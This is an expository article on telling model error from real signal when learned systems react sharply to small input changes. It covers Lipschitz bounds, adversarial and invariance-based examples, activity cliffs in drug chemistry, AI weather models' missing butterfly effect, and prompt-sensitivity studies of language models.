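# When an automated system reacts sharply to a small input change: telling a model error from a real signal

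## What does it mean to react sharply to a small change?

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. An image classifier learns from labelled photographs, a language model learns from a large body of text, and a model that predicts the properties of molecules learns from laboratory measurements. All of them sometimes react sharply, which means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. A sharp reaction may be a fault in the model, or it may be right, since the world has real thresholds and a model can pick up one that people cannot see.

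### From input to score to decision

A learned system is a mathematical function that takes an input x (the pixels of a photograph, a sentence, a sensor reading) and computes one or more numbers, called scores. A simple rule then turns the scores into a decision. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, start with the simplest case, a linear classifier. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers "class A" if the total is zero or more and "class B" if it is negative. A system with many classes computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches from one answer to another.

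The ground truth is the correct answer for an input, whether or not anyone knows it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats it as an imaginary "labeling oracle", a function that gives every possible input its true label or marks it as having none (a square of random static is not a picture of any digit). The ground truth also has a boundary, where the correct label changes. Training pushes the model's boundary towards it, but nothing guarantees that the two coincide.

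An invented example separates a flipped decision from a steep score. A tank has a pressure alarm. It reads the pressure x, computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-1)}}$$

and sounds when the score reaches 0.5. The number k sets how steeply the score climbs. Now the pressure rises from 0.99 to 1.01.

| | Score at 0.99 | Score at 1.01 | Slope between the two | Steepest slope anywhere | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
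| k = 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | about 1 | 1 | off, then on |
| k = 400 | 0.02 | 0.98 | about 48 | 100 | off, then on |

Whether a reaction counts as sharp depends on whether one looks at the score or the alarm. The alarm flips in both rows. In the first row, the score barely moves, and the alarm flips only because the threshold of 0.5 lies between 0.49 and 0.51. In the second row, the score jumps. An operator who hears the alarm but cannot see the score cannot tell the two cases apart. The score can also jump without changing the alarm. With k = 400, a rise in the input from 1.001 to 1.01 takes the score from 0.60 to 0.98, but the alarm is already on and stays on.

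A language model's scores can move without a matching change in its answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a …" and the same prompt without the "not". On the negated prompts, the right word outscored the wrong one in only 45–58% of cases, which is roughly chance. Adding the negation shifted the balance of scores towards the right word in 95–98% of pairs, but often by too little to put that word ahead.

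### Slope and the Lipschitz bound

The slope in the table is the change in the score divided by the change in the input:

$$\frac{|f(x') - f(x)|}{|x' - x|}$$

The slope applies only to the pair of inputs used to calculate it. With k = 400, it is about 48 across the threshold but below 1 between 1.01 and 1.03, because the score has almost reached its maximum there.

A Lipschitz bound covers all pairs at once. It is a number K such that

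$$|f(u) - f(v)| \le K\,|u - v| \quad \text{for every } u \text{ and } v.$$

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, for a smooth function like this one, the smallest such K is the steepest slope anywhere on the curve. They also prove that this constant is exactly 1/4 for the S-shaped curve used here when k = 1, where some earlier papers had given 1. Multiplying the input by k multiplies the constant by k, so it is k/4, or 1 and 100 for the two alarms.

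The bound guarantees that no input change smaller than the margin (the score's distance from the threshold) divided by K can flip the decision. At a pressure of 1.01, the gentle alarm has a margin of 0.01 and a K of 1, so it is safe against changes up to about 0.01, which is the actual distance to the boundary. The steep alarm has a margin of 0.48 and a K of 100, so the guarantee covers only changes up to 0.0048. This is still correct, but it is only about half the actual distance to the boundary, which is the same for both alarms.

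These bounds become much more pessimistic for large networks. The quick method multiplies together a bound for each layer, and Luo and colleagues describe the result as typically loose. The steepest slope near a single input gives a tighter bound, but *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing it exactly is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently as networks grow. The standard attention mechanism in language models has no finite bound over all possible inputs, because its steepness grows with the size of the input and the length of the text.

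Measuring slopes on a handful of trial inputs is easier, but it gives only a lower bound on K. Random trials are especially uninformative. Bastounis and colleagues report that classifiers are typically far less vulnerable to random changes than to changes computed from the model's own gradients, so a system can pass many random trials and still have a very steep slope in a direction that none of them tested.

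Neither number refers to the ground truth. A small K doesn't even prevent flips, as the gentle alarm shows.

### Small by which measure?

For a single pressure reading, |x' − x| is an obvious measure of how much the input changed. A photograph may consist of a million numbers, and there are many ways to combine a million differences into one, such as taking the largest change to any pixel, adding up all the changes, or counting the pixels that differ. If each of a million pixels is brightened by a thousandth of the full scale, the change is 0.001 by the first measure and 1,000 by the second. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 by both. Bastounis and colleagues state that what counts as small is "a matter of choice".

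Simple measures of this kind also fail to track what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues altered a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, once by replacing the bird with a pineapple and once by adding random speckle. Both versions were exactly the same Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) from the original, but a person would call the first a different picture and the second a noisy copy. The researchers also turned a handwritten "3" into a "5" by altering 20 pixels.

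Text needs another measure, since sentences vary in length and there is nothing halfway between two letters. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one specified detail. They are four characters apart, counting the space, but "Madrid" correctly answers only the first. "Name the Spanish capital" is much further from the first question but has the same answer.

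Abad Rocamora and colleagues built classifiers with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change per character edit. On a collection of news articles, they could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same under any one edit for 38.8% of texts, and under any two edits for 13.9%. Two edits are enough to turn "max" into "min". Ignoring that change is probably harmless when sorting news by topic, but in a programming task, a system proven stable against any two edits would disregard a reversed instruction.

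The natural remedy would be a distance measure that always places inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the original task. With such a measure and one correctly labelled example of each class, we could classify every new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example, which by assumption is always right.

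Distances inside a trained model may also fail to track how much a text's meaning has changed. In one comparison in *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), rewording a text without changing its meaning sometimes shifted the model's internal geometry more than an edit that changed the meaning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the edits mixed changes of content with changes of wording.

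### The four cases

After a small change of input, the ground truth has either changed or stayed the same, and so has the output.

| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground truth stays the same** | correct stability | over-sensitivity |
| **Ground truth changes** | under-sensitivity, or excessive invariance | correct reaction |

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image networks are both "too sensitive" to irrelevant changes and "too invariant" to relevant ones. Over-sensitivity had received most of the attention until then, largely through adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer.

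Current language models also show both. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making harmless edits to text, gives a few examples in which a doubled space, a typo or a swap of easily confused words changed a model's answer, although a separate language model had judged the two versions equivalent in meaning. Because these examples were picked, they show that over-sensitivity occurs but not how often.

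Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured under-sensitivity in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how often it gave the same answer again, such as "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The eight models repeated their answers in 37–71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. The six open-source models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

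In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) swapped single words, such as "max" and "min", in 50 programming problems. Only 54% of the programs written by six mid-2025 models showed any reaction to the change. Even that figure is too high, because the study counted a program as reacting if it failed the tests for the original problem, and a broken program also fails them.

Training a classifier not to react to small changes can make it miss changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, report that classifiers trained this way were more likely to miss real changes than classifiers without that training. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then altered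 digits within that limit. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the digits altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people now read as a different digit.

The table assumes that the system's first answer was right, as the formal definitions of Tramèr and colleagues do. If that answer was wrong, a changed output may be a correction even when the ground truth stayed the same. If the ground truth did change, a new output is a correct reaction only if it is the new right answer, not another wrong one.

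### Why the output alone cannot settle it

If the tank's seam begins to fail at a pressure of 1.00, the jump from silence to alarm between 0.99 and 1.01 is a correct reaction. If the seam holds until 1.20 and the alarm learned its threshold from badly labelled examples, the tank is safe at both pressures and the same jump is over-sensitivity. The alarm's scores, slope, Lipschitz constant and noise are identical in both cases. Whether the jump is correct depends on the pressure at which the steel seam fails.

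To place a reaction in the table, one has to compare the output with the ground truth, and researchers mostly have to use a substitute for it. Tramèr and colleagues asked a group of people to label each altered digit and accepted a label when at least 70% agreed. *perturber* used a language model as judge. Sometimes the right answer is unclear. Ismailov and Asanova also deleted 90% of the words in their programming problems but kept the function name, and the models still solved the original task in 85% of cases. The paper describes such deletions as noise that a model should ignore or ask about, but elsewhere it treats these successes as a failing, calling the models "robust to noise when they should fail".

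People usually assume that any input change below a certain size leaves the correct answer the same, so they count every flip in the output below that size as an error. This assumption fails for the "3" that became a "5" and for activity cliffs, which are pairs of nearly identical molecules with very different biological effects. Bastounis and colleagues give a geometrical example in which it fails almost everywhere. Points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and each point's true class is its hemisphere, north or south. In high dimensions, nearly all the points are close to the equator; with n = 10,000, at least 99% lie within 0.1 of it. Even a classifier that is never wrong would therefore change its answer for almost any point after a small move across the equator. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the example proves nothing about a particular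 image classifier, but it does show that frequent flips alone don't prove a fault.

Outside the laboratory there is usually no panel of labellers either. The user has the input, the output and perhaps the score, and would have little reason to run the model if the correct answer were easy to look up. An engineer could settle the case of the tank by pressurising a spare one until it leaked, but the operator who hears the alarm has to decide before anyone can do that.

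## When is a sharp reaction correct?

A sharp reaction is correct when the right answer changes as abruptly as the output does. Chemistry has many measured examples, because laboratories have tested large families of nearly identical molecules and recorded how strongly each one acts.

### Activity cliffs

Drug chemists normally expect molecules with similar structures to have similar effects. In an activity cliff, two molecules with almost the same structure act on the same protein, but one is far more potent. A common measure of potency is K<sub>i</sub>, roughly the concentration at which a molecule occupies half of the protein's binding sites, so a lower K<sub>i</sub> means a more potent molecule. *GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 30 proteins in which a pair counts as a cliff if at least one of three similarity scores exceeds 0.9 and the K<sub>i</sub> values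 differ at least tenfold, which is one unit on the logarithmic scale chemists use, pK<sub>i</sub> = −log₁₀ K<sub>i</sub>.

The Structure–Activity Landscape Index (SALI), which Guha and Van Drie introduced, measures how steep a cliff is:

$$\text{SALI} = \frac{|P_A - P_B|}{1 - s}$$

P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the two potencies on the logarithmic scale, and s is the similarity of the two structures, from 0 to 1. Suppose molecule A has a K<sub>i</sub> of 1,000 nanomolar and molecule B has one of 10 nanomolar, which gives pK<sub>i</sub> values of 6 and 8. If their similarity is 0.95, SALI is 2/0.05 = 40. Two unrelated molecules with pK<sub>i</sub> values of 6 and 8 and a similarity of 0.2 have a SALI of 2/0.8 = 2.5.

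SALI is a slope like the one computed for the pressure alarm, with 1 − s as the distance, and *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one. An accurate model therefore has to react sharply to the small difference between A and B. A model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 could separate its predictions for them by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 units. The true gap is 2 units, so the model would be wrong by at least 0.75 units, more than a factor of five, on at least one of the two molecules.

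The similarity score depends on how one describes a molecule to a computer. A fingerprint lists the small fragments that a molecule contains, while a learned description comes from a neural network. Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues counted cliffs, pairs with at least 90% similarity and more than a tenfold difference in potency, among 1,924 compounds that laboratories had tested against a protein of the COVID-19 virus. They found 142 cliffs with one common fingerprint, 752 with a learned description and 7,903 with another fingerprint, a 55-fold range. Some of this range comes from using one cutoff for different scales. The lowest count used the Tanimoto formula for comparing fingerprints and the highest used the Dice formula, and a Dice score of 0.90 corresponds to a Tanimoto score of only about 0.82. The choice of description doesn't change the measured potencies, but it does change whether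 the step between two molecules counts as small, and so whether a jump in the output counts as sharp.

Some descriptions of molecules leave out the structural difference behind a sharp change in potency. Stereoisomers are molecules with the same atoms and bonds in a different three-dimensional arrangement, and they can differ in potency. All the fingerprints in the study put stereoisomers at distance zero, which leaves SALI undefined unless a small constant is added to the denominator. A model that gets only such a fingerprint as input must make the same prediction for both stereoisomers, even when their potencies differ.

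In *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, Cuccarese (2026) asked whether anyone can locate cliffs before measuring them. He extracted 25 million pairs of molecules that differ only in the group attached at one position, covering 50 protein targets. For each position, he divided every change in potency by one plus the number of non-hydrogen atoms in the larger group, then took the average. This is his own variant of SALI, which uses the size of the edit in place of 1 − s. A model given only the structure picked a molecule's most cliff-prone position on its first attempt in 53% of cases, compared with 27% for random choice. It did about equally well on molecules with unfamiliar cores.

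The paper attributes this success to the three-dimensional surroundings of each position, but its own comparison hardly supports that. On a ranking measure where random order scores 0.839, the full model scored 0.910, and a version that used only the number of atoms and rings in the core scored 0.909.

An attempt to predict which change to make at a position failed. Cuccarese used a model to rank 11 kinds of change, such as a larger group or one that attracts electrons more strongly, by expected effect. The rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.268, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and the same model reached 0.199 after training on shuffled data. On unfamiliar cores the correlation fell to −0.31, which is worse than guessing. A chemist can therefore estimate from the structure alone roughly where small changes matter most, but still has to make and test a molecule to learn whether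 a particular change matters.

Learned models often miss cliffs. A graph neural network represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and each layer mixes every atom's numbers with those of its neighbours. After several layers the differences between atoms fade, and two molecules that differ at one atom can end up with almost the same internal description. For one protein, Kim and colleagues compared the potency gap of each cliff pair with the distance between the two molecules' internal descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.04 and 0.10 for two standard graph networks and 0.21 for their own design, which keeps a separate path for local detail. Across the benchmark, the new network's typical error was still higher on molecules that belong to a cliff (0.76 logarithmic units) than on the others (0.62), and a much simpler method based on fingerprints did about as well on the cliff molecules,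 at 0.75.

### Small edits that change the right answer

In language, changing one word can change the right answer, as changing one atom can in a molecule. To build a contrast set, an expert slightly edits an example from a test set so that the right answer changes. In an invented case, changing "The ending surprised me and I loved it" to "The ending surprised me and I hated it" changes the review's correct label from positive to negative. In tasks that pair a sentence with a picture, the expert can change a word or substitute a similar picture. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes adversarial examples as almost the opposite method, because they change the model's decision but not the right answer.

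A model that answers a whole contrast set correctly was right to react sharply each time. Its score is still only an upper bound on how closely its decision boundary follows the true one, because experts write only a handful of edits around each example and the model may fail on others.

Mathematics problems suit this kind of test because the right answer is rarely disputed. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) distinguishes simple edits, which leave the solution method intact, from hard edits, which make the original method fail. For instance, five people can stand in a row in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. Changing five to six is a simple edit, and the same multiplication gives 720. Adding to the original five-person problem that Ann and Bob refuse to stand next to each other is a hard edit, and the answer becomes 72. A system that has only learned to multiply downwards from the number of people would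 pass the simple edit and fail the hard one. Earlier collections such as GSM-Symbolic, which swapped names and numbers, contained only simple edits and so could not expose this failure.

*ReverseMath* (2026) turns problems around so that they ask for a different quantity, and reports that models sometimes still give the original answer. In one example, the original answer was 20. The model correctly computed the new answer, 100 − 101 = −1, but then wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative and changed the calculation to "100-|-1|=20". The objection is reasonable, but 100 − 1 is 99, and nothing in the calculation leads to 20, the answer to the original problem. Models repeated original answers more often on older benchmarks, which are more likely to have been in their training data. This is consistent with the models having memorised the answers, though older and newer benchmarks also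 differ in other ways.

*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model examples of the new rules, and counts how often the model still gives the ordinary answer, which is usually wrong under the new rules. The weaker models kept reverting to ordinary arithmetic even after many examples, and the strongest models tested did so less. This is under-sensitivity, as with the negations in the previous section.

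### Weather forecasts that react too little

A model that misses a real change usually gives a wrong answer. In weather forecasting, however, the models that react too little to small disturbances are among the most accurate.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states of the weather drift apart. The butterfly effect, in the strict sense that meteorologists use, also means that smaller differences grow faster. If errors doubled every day whatever their size, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A further thousandfold improvement would add another ten days. But because smaller errors grow faster, each improvement adds less than the one before, which puts a finite limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast.

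Physics-based forecasting programs solve the equations of motion for the air and reproduce this behaviour. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, and they produce longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. They are about as accurate as the physics-based programs, but Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that the AI models lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*.

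Their test starts from the recorded weather on one date in each month of 2020 and 2021. For each date they made 16 copies, added a slightly different smooth random disturbance to each, ran the copies forward and measured how far the winds spread apart. They repeated the experiment with disturbances as small as a thousandth of the original size. In the physics-based programs, the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, small disturbances grew at the same steady rate as larger ones, so the smallest stayed tiny for much longer. The AI models' copies do drift apart, so the models are still chaotic, but they react far too little to very small changes.

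Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast processes. For example, data with one snapshot every 24 hours and one value for each patch tens of kilometres wide don't show individual gusts or young thunderclouds. In the real atmosphere, errors grow quickly at these small scales and spread to larger ones. A network trained without the small scales can still learn their average effect on large weather systems, but it lacks the fast-growing errors that would spread to those systems.

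The researchers tested the explanation on the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. They trained networks of identical design on different versions of its data, with or without the fast variables and with longer or shorter steps between snapshots. The networks trained on the least complete data failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. Those trained on complete data came close to reproducing it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. In the network trained without the fast variables, small errors in the slow ones grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

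A real weather model behaved similarly. Pangu-Weather, an AI system, comes with separate networks for time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, so they can be compared without new training. Forecasts are usually counted as useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather is at least 0.6. With the 24-hour network, small disturbances grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With the 1-hour network, the growth of small disturbances came close to that in a physics-based program, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

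Sensitivity to small disturbances probably does not explain all of that fall. The 1-hour network must run 24 times to cover a day, so it has many more chances to add its own errors. It also develops physically impossible behaviour near the poles, and at the smallest scales its copies spread further apart than real weather could. The researchers left out latitudes beyond 60° when they measured the spread, and they call the growth "butterfly-like" because they do not claim it is the real effect. They also ruled out rounding errors in graphics chips, a known source of false butterfly effects, by using more precise arithmetic and checking that undisturbed copies stayed identical. The Lorenz experiment is stronger evidence for the explanation because it also varied which variables the data contained while holding the step length fixed.

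The loss of accuracy makes sense because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and a network adds a small error at every step. A model with the full butterfly effect amplifies all of these errors, while a model trained on coarse data damps their growth and still captures much of the average effect of the small scales.

The same damping is a defect in other uses. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty, so runs that stay too close together make a forecast look more certain than it is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also suspect that the missing small scales contribute to AI models' poor record on unprecedented extremes, and they are most concerned about long-term climate simulations. They add that a mismatch with a physics-based program does not prove an AI model wrong, because what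 meteorologists know about error growth comes largely from such programs.

Some newer models are designed to produce a range of forecasts. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them with a physics-based ensemble and concludes that they also poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence is limited because it covers only one starting date and because, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the four models began with as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, which left no early growth for them to reproduce. Only NeuralGCM-ENS began with much less spread, and it did not catch up.

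### Why not train models to be steady?

Harmless changes often flip a model's answer, so an obvious remedy is to train the model to keep its answer unchanged within some distance of every training example. The 2019 paper led by Jacobsen describes the extreme case, a useless classifier that no change can flip because it gives the same answer to every input.

A less extreme example in the same paper has both faults. The task is to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier computes each point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it gets nearly every ordinary test point right. If only the ignored coordinates of a point on the inner sphere increase until it lies on the outer sphere, the classifier still answers "inner", which is now wrong. If a point on the outer sphere slides along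 the surface so that its ignored coordinates grow and the others shrink, the classifier computes a shorter distance and answers "inner", although the right answer is still "outer". Testing only for unwanted flips would find nothing wrong on the inner sphere.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the downside of steadiness on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They drew 100 test digits at random. For each, an algorithm searched the training images for the closest example of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original towards that example within a fixed limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The table gives the share of alterations that turned one digit into another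 by the 70% rule from the previous section.

| Limit on the alteration | Made by | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| few pixels (about 26 in successful cases) | algorithm | 55% |
| up to 0.3 per pixel | algorithm | 21% |
| up to 0.3 per pixel | hand | 26% |
| up to 0.4 per pixel | algorithm | 37% |
| up to 0.4 per pixel | hand | 88% |

The provably steady classifier from the previous section kept the original label on 96% of the digits that the algorithm had altered by up to 0.4 per pixel. It therefore kept the original label on nearly all of the altered digits that people read as a new digit.

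When changing a few pixels made people read a digit differently, an ordinary network gave the new label in 80% of cases, while three networks with defences against small changes gave it in 38–58%. When the changes were instead up to 0.3 per pixel, the ordinary network gave the new label in 33% of cases and two of the defended networks never did. The samples are small, but the defended networks missed more of the real changes throughout.

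A classifier can be very steady because it ignores changes that matter. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1), so a classifier that first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 will ignore almost any change of less than 0.5. A person can easily read a "4" whose extra strokes are mid-grey, but rounding erases those strokes, and the resulting image may be identical to a "1".

Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem, because MNIST's digits are centred and tidy, and hardly any lie between two classes. The dataset also has shortcuts that survive large changes. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit "8" fairly well there, although it has little to do with what makes an 8. Tramèr and colleagues found that rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem, but networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

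A better limit does not solve the problem when the distance measure does not match human judgement. With a small limit, the model can still flip on larger harmless changes, and with a large one it is bound to miss some changes that alter the class. This is true however the guarantee is obtained, including by randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. For photographs the argument is mostly theoretical so far, because Tramèr and colleagues had no strongly steady classifiers to test. They cite a pattern that makes a cat look like a printed shower curtain while changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels, and a classifier may have to tell those two categories apart.

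An unmodified network can still be insensitive to changes that matter, as the 33% result shows. Jacobsen and colleagues had already demonstrated this in 2018 with a network that can run backwards. Its final layer holds the class scores and a remainder that plays no part in the decision. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They blame the standard training objective, which rewards a correct label but gives no further reward for using the rest of the evidence in the picture once a few patterns are enough to predict that label.

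Later work supports the tradeoff and suggests that training can reduce it. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that training against unwanted flips left networks with little or no protection against missed changes. Training on both kinds of altered image together gave the best overall accuracy across a wide range of weightings between the two. One algorithm generated all the missed-change images, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of change.

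The scoring of such tests can reward a model for keeping its answer when it should change it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people small colour photographs that common attack methods had altered, and people often misread them too. The standard score still counts the original label as correct, so a model loses points for agreeing with what people see in the altered photograph.

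Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied classifiers of everyday photographs that had been trained to keep their answers steady under small input changes. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of these classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each image. Seventeen other classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%. The images were unusually hard by design, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

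## When is a sharp reaction a fault?

A sharp reaction is a fault when the output changes but the right answer does not. To find such faults, researchers usually make a change that should not matter, such as rewording a question, and count how often the answer changes. This count can be misleading because overly rigid scoring can make the same answer look different, and a model's answer can change when it picks words at random or rounds numbers differently. Only the remaining changes are responses to the input, which someone may have designed to fool the model.

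### The scoring method

Language models have a reputation for prompt sensitivity, meaning that their performance depends on how a request (the prompt) is worded. Early measurements found large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and 54.86% with its best.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of this variation comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six collections of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each. The templates kept the questions the same but varied the phrasing and layout, such as whether the answer options had letters or numbers.

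Common scoring methods are rigid. For multiple-choice questions, a program may ignore the model's written answer and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. A model that would normally begin with "The answer is" gives every bare option a low probability, and the layout may then determine which option's probability is highest. For open questions, a program may count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. "Myocardial infarction" would score zero against "heart attack" because they share no words, although they mean the same thing.

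Hua and colleagues compared these methods with using a language model to judge whether each written answer matched the reference in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a collection of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when a program compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. On a collection of mathematics problems, where the conventional program could already recognise equivalent expressions, both methods showed similarly little sensitivity. The problem is therefore rigid matching rather than automatic scoring in general.

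The researchers suggest that evaluation methods may explain more of the reported sensitivity than any weakness in the models. Their data support this better for average scores than for single answers. People also checked all 12 answers to each of 50 questions per collection. In the table, ranking agreement is the average rank correlation between the orderings of the same four open models under different templates. The last column gives the share of sampled questions that Gemma-2 got right with every template or wrong with every template.

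| Collection | Ranking agreement, option probabilities | Ranking agreement, judge | Always right or always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

Across all six collections, 27% of the sampled questions got a right answer with some templates and a wrong one with others. Average accuracy doesn't show this, because switching templates can make ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right without changing the average. The models always took the most probable next word, so random word choice did not cause the differences.

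Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, examined individual answers to 200 medical exam questions. A language model reworded each question ten times. After checks by programs that test whether one text implies another, by two other language models and by a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained. Sixteen small open models then answered them. Depending on the model and the question collection, 7–17% of the rewordings changed the answer. For 15–37% of the questions, the model answered at least one version correctly and at least one incorrectly.

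These figures come from option probabilities, the method Hua and colleagues criticise. Their criticism applies less here because only the question changed, while the instructions, options and labels stayed the same. The most probable letter may still differ from the answer the model would have written.

The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they report different things. Hua and colleagues varied the template and emphasise average accuracy, while Alkaeed and colleagues varied the question and count changed answers. The closest comparable measure is the share of questions that received both right and wrong answers, which was 27% in the first study and 15–37% in the second. The models and questions differed, so the similarity may be partly luck, but the results don't contradict each other. Better scoring removes most of the swings in average accuracy, but a substantial minority of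 individual answers still depend on the wording.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026), a paper by one member of the medical team, makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Alkaeed tested older models such as GPT-3.5 on 100 questions for each kind of change and concluded that medical language models "are not inherently safe". The main scores measure how closely a response resembles a reference text. For GPT-3.5, one of these scores fell from 92 to 87 when the sentence structure changed, but that does not show whether the diagnosis changed. Such scores can also rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar.

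In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. They collected one answer per version from the model Qwen-plus and had another model rate the quality of each answer from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average ratings also had ratings that varied less between versions, which the researchers call a scaling law.

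The study's design makes that finding hard to interpret. Some variants added unrelated background or vague terms such as "roughly", so the requests were not all quite equivalent, yet the judge compared every answer with the original instruction. The judge was also told to use the whole scale and to give different ratings for even subtle differences. The study collected only one answer per version, so it has no measure of the noise floor, which is how much results vary when the same input is run again. The scale would also produce some of the pattern, because ratings that average 95 cannot spread as far as ratings that average 70 when the maximum is 100.

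Xie and colleagues also rewrote prompts with technical terms and explicit directions, which cut the variation in ratings for coding tasks by about 40%. In their example, they replaced a request for a function that sorts a list with a request for one that uses a particular sorting algorithm. The original request has many right answers, so a model that gives a different one each time has not made a mistake.

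### Random sampling of outputs

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and most chat systems then draw one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore end in different answers. Suppose that a model answers "yes" with probability p to one wording of a question and q to another. The two answers differ with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p).$$

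With p = 0.90 and q = 0.88, the answers to the two wordings differ 19.6% of the time. If we ask the first wording twice, the answers still differ 18% of the time, so the rewording accounts for very little of the disagreement.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive form ("Does X work for Y?") or a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). Another language model read each answer and recorded which way it said the evidence pointed. Answers to opposite wordings agreed 72.0% of the time, and answers to the same positive question, asked twice, agreed 76.2% of the time. Nearly 24 of the 28 points of disagreement therefore appear even when the wording stays the same, and without the repeated question, one would blame the wording for all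 28.

The difference of about 4 points is statistically significant. It rose to nearly 8 points in conversations where the user pressed the same view over several turns. However, the researchers repeated only the positive questions. If negative questions produce more variable answers, part of the gap is also due to chance. The model that read the answers may have added errors too.

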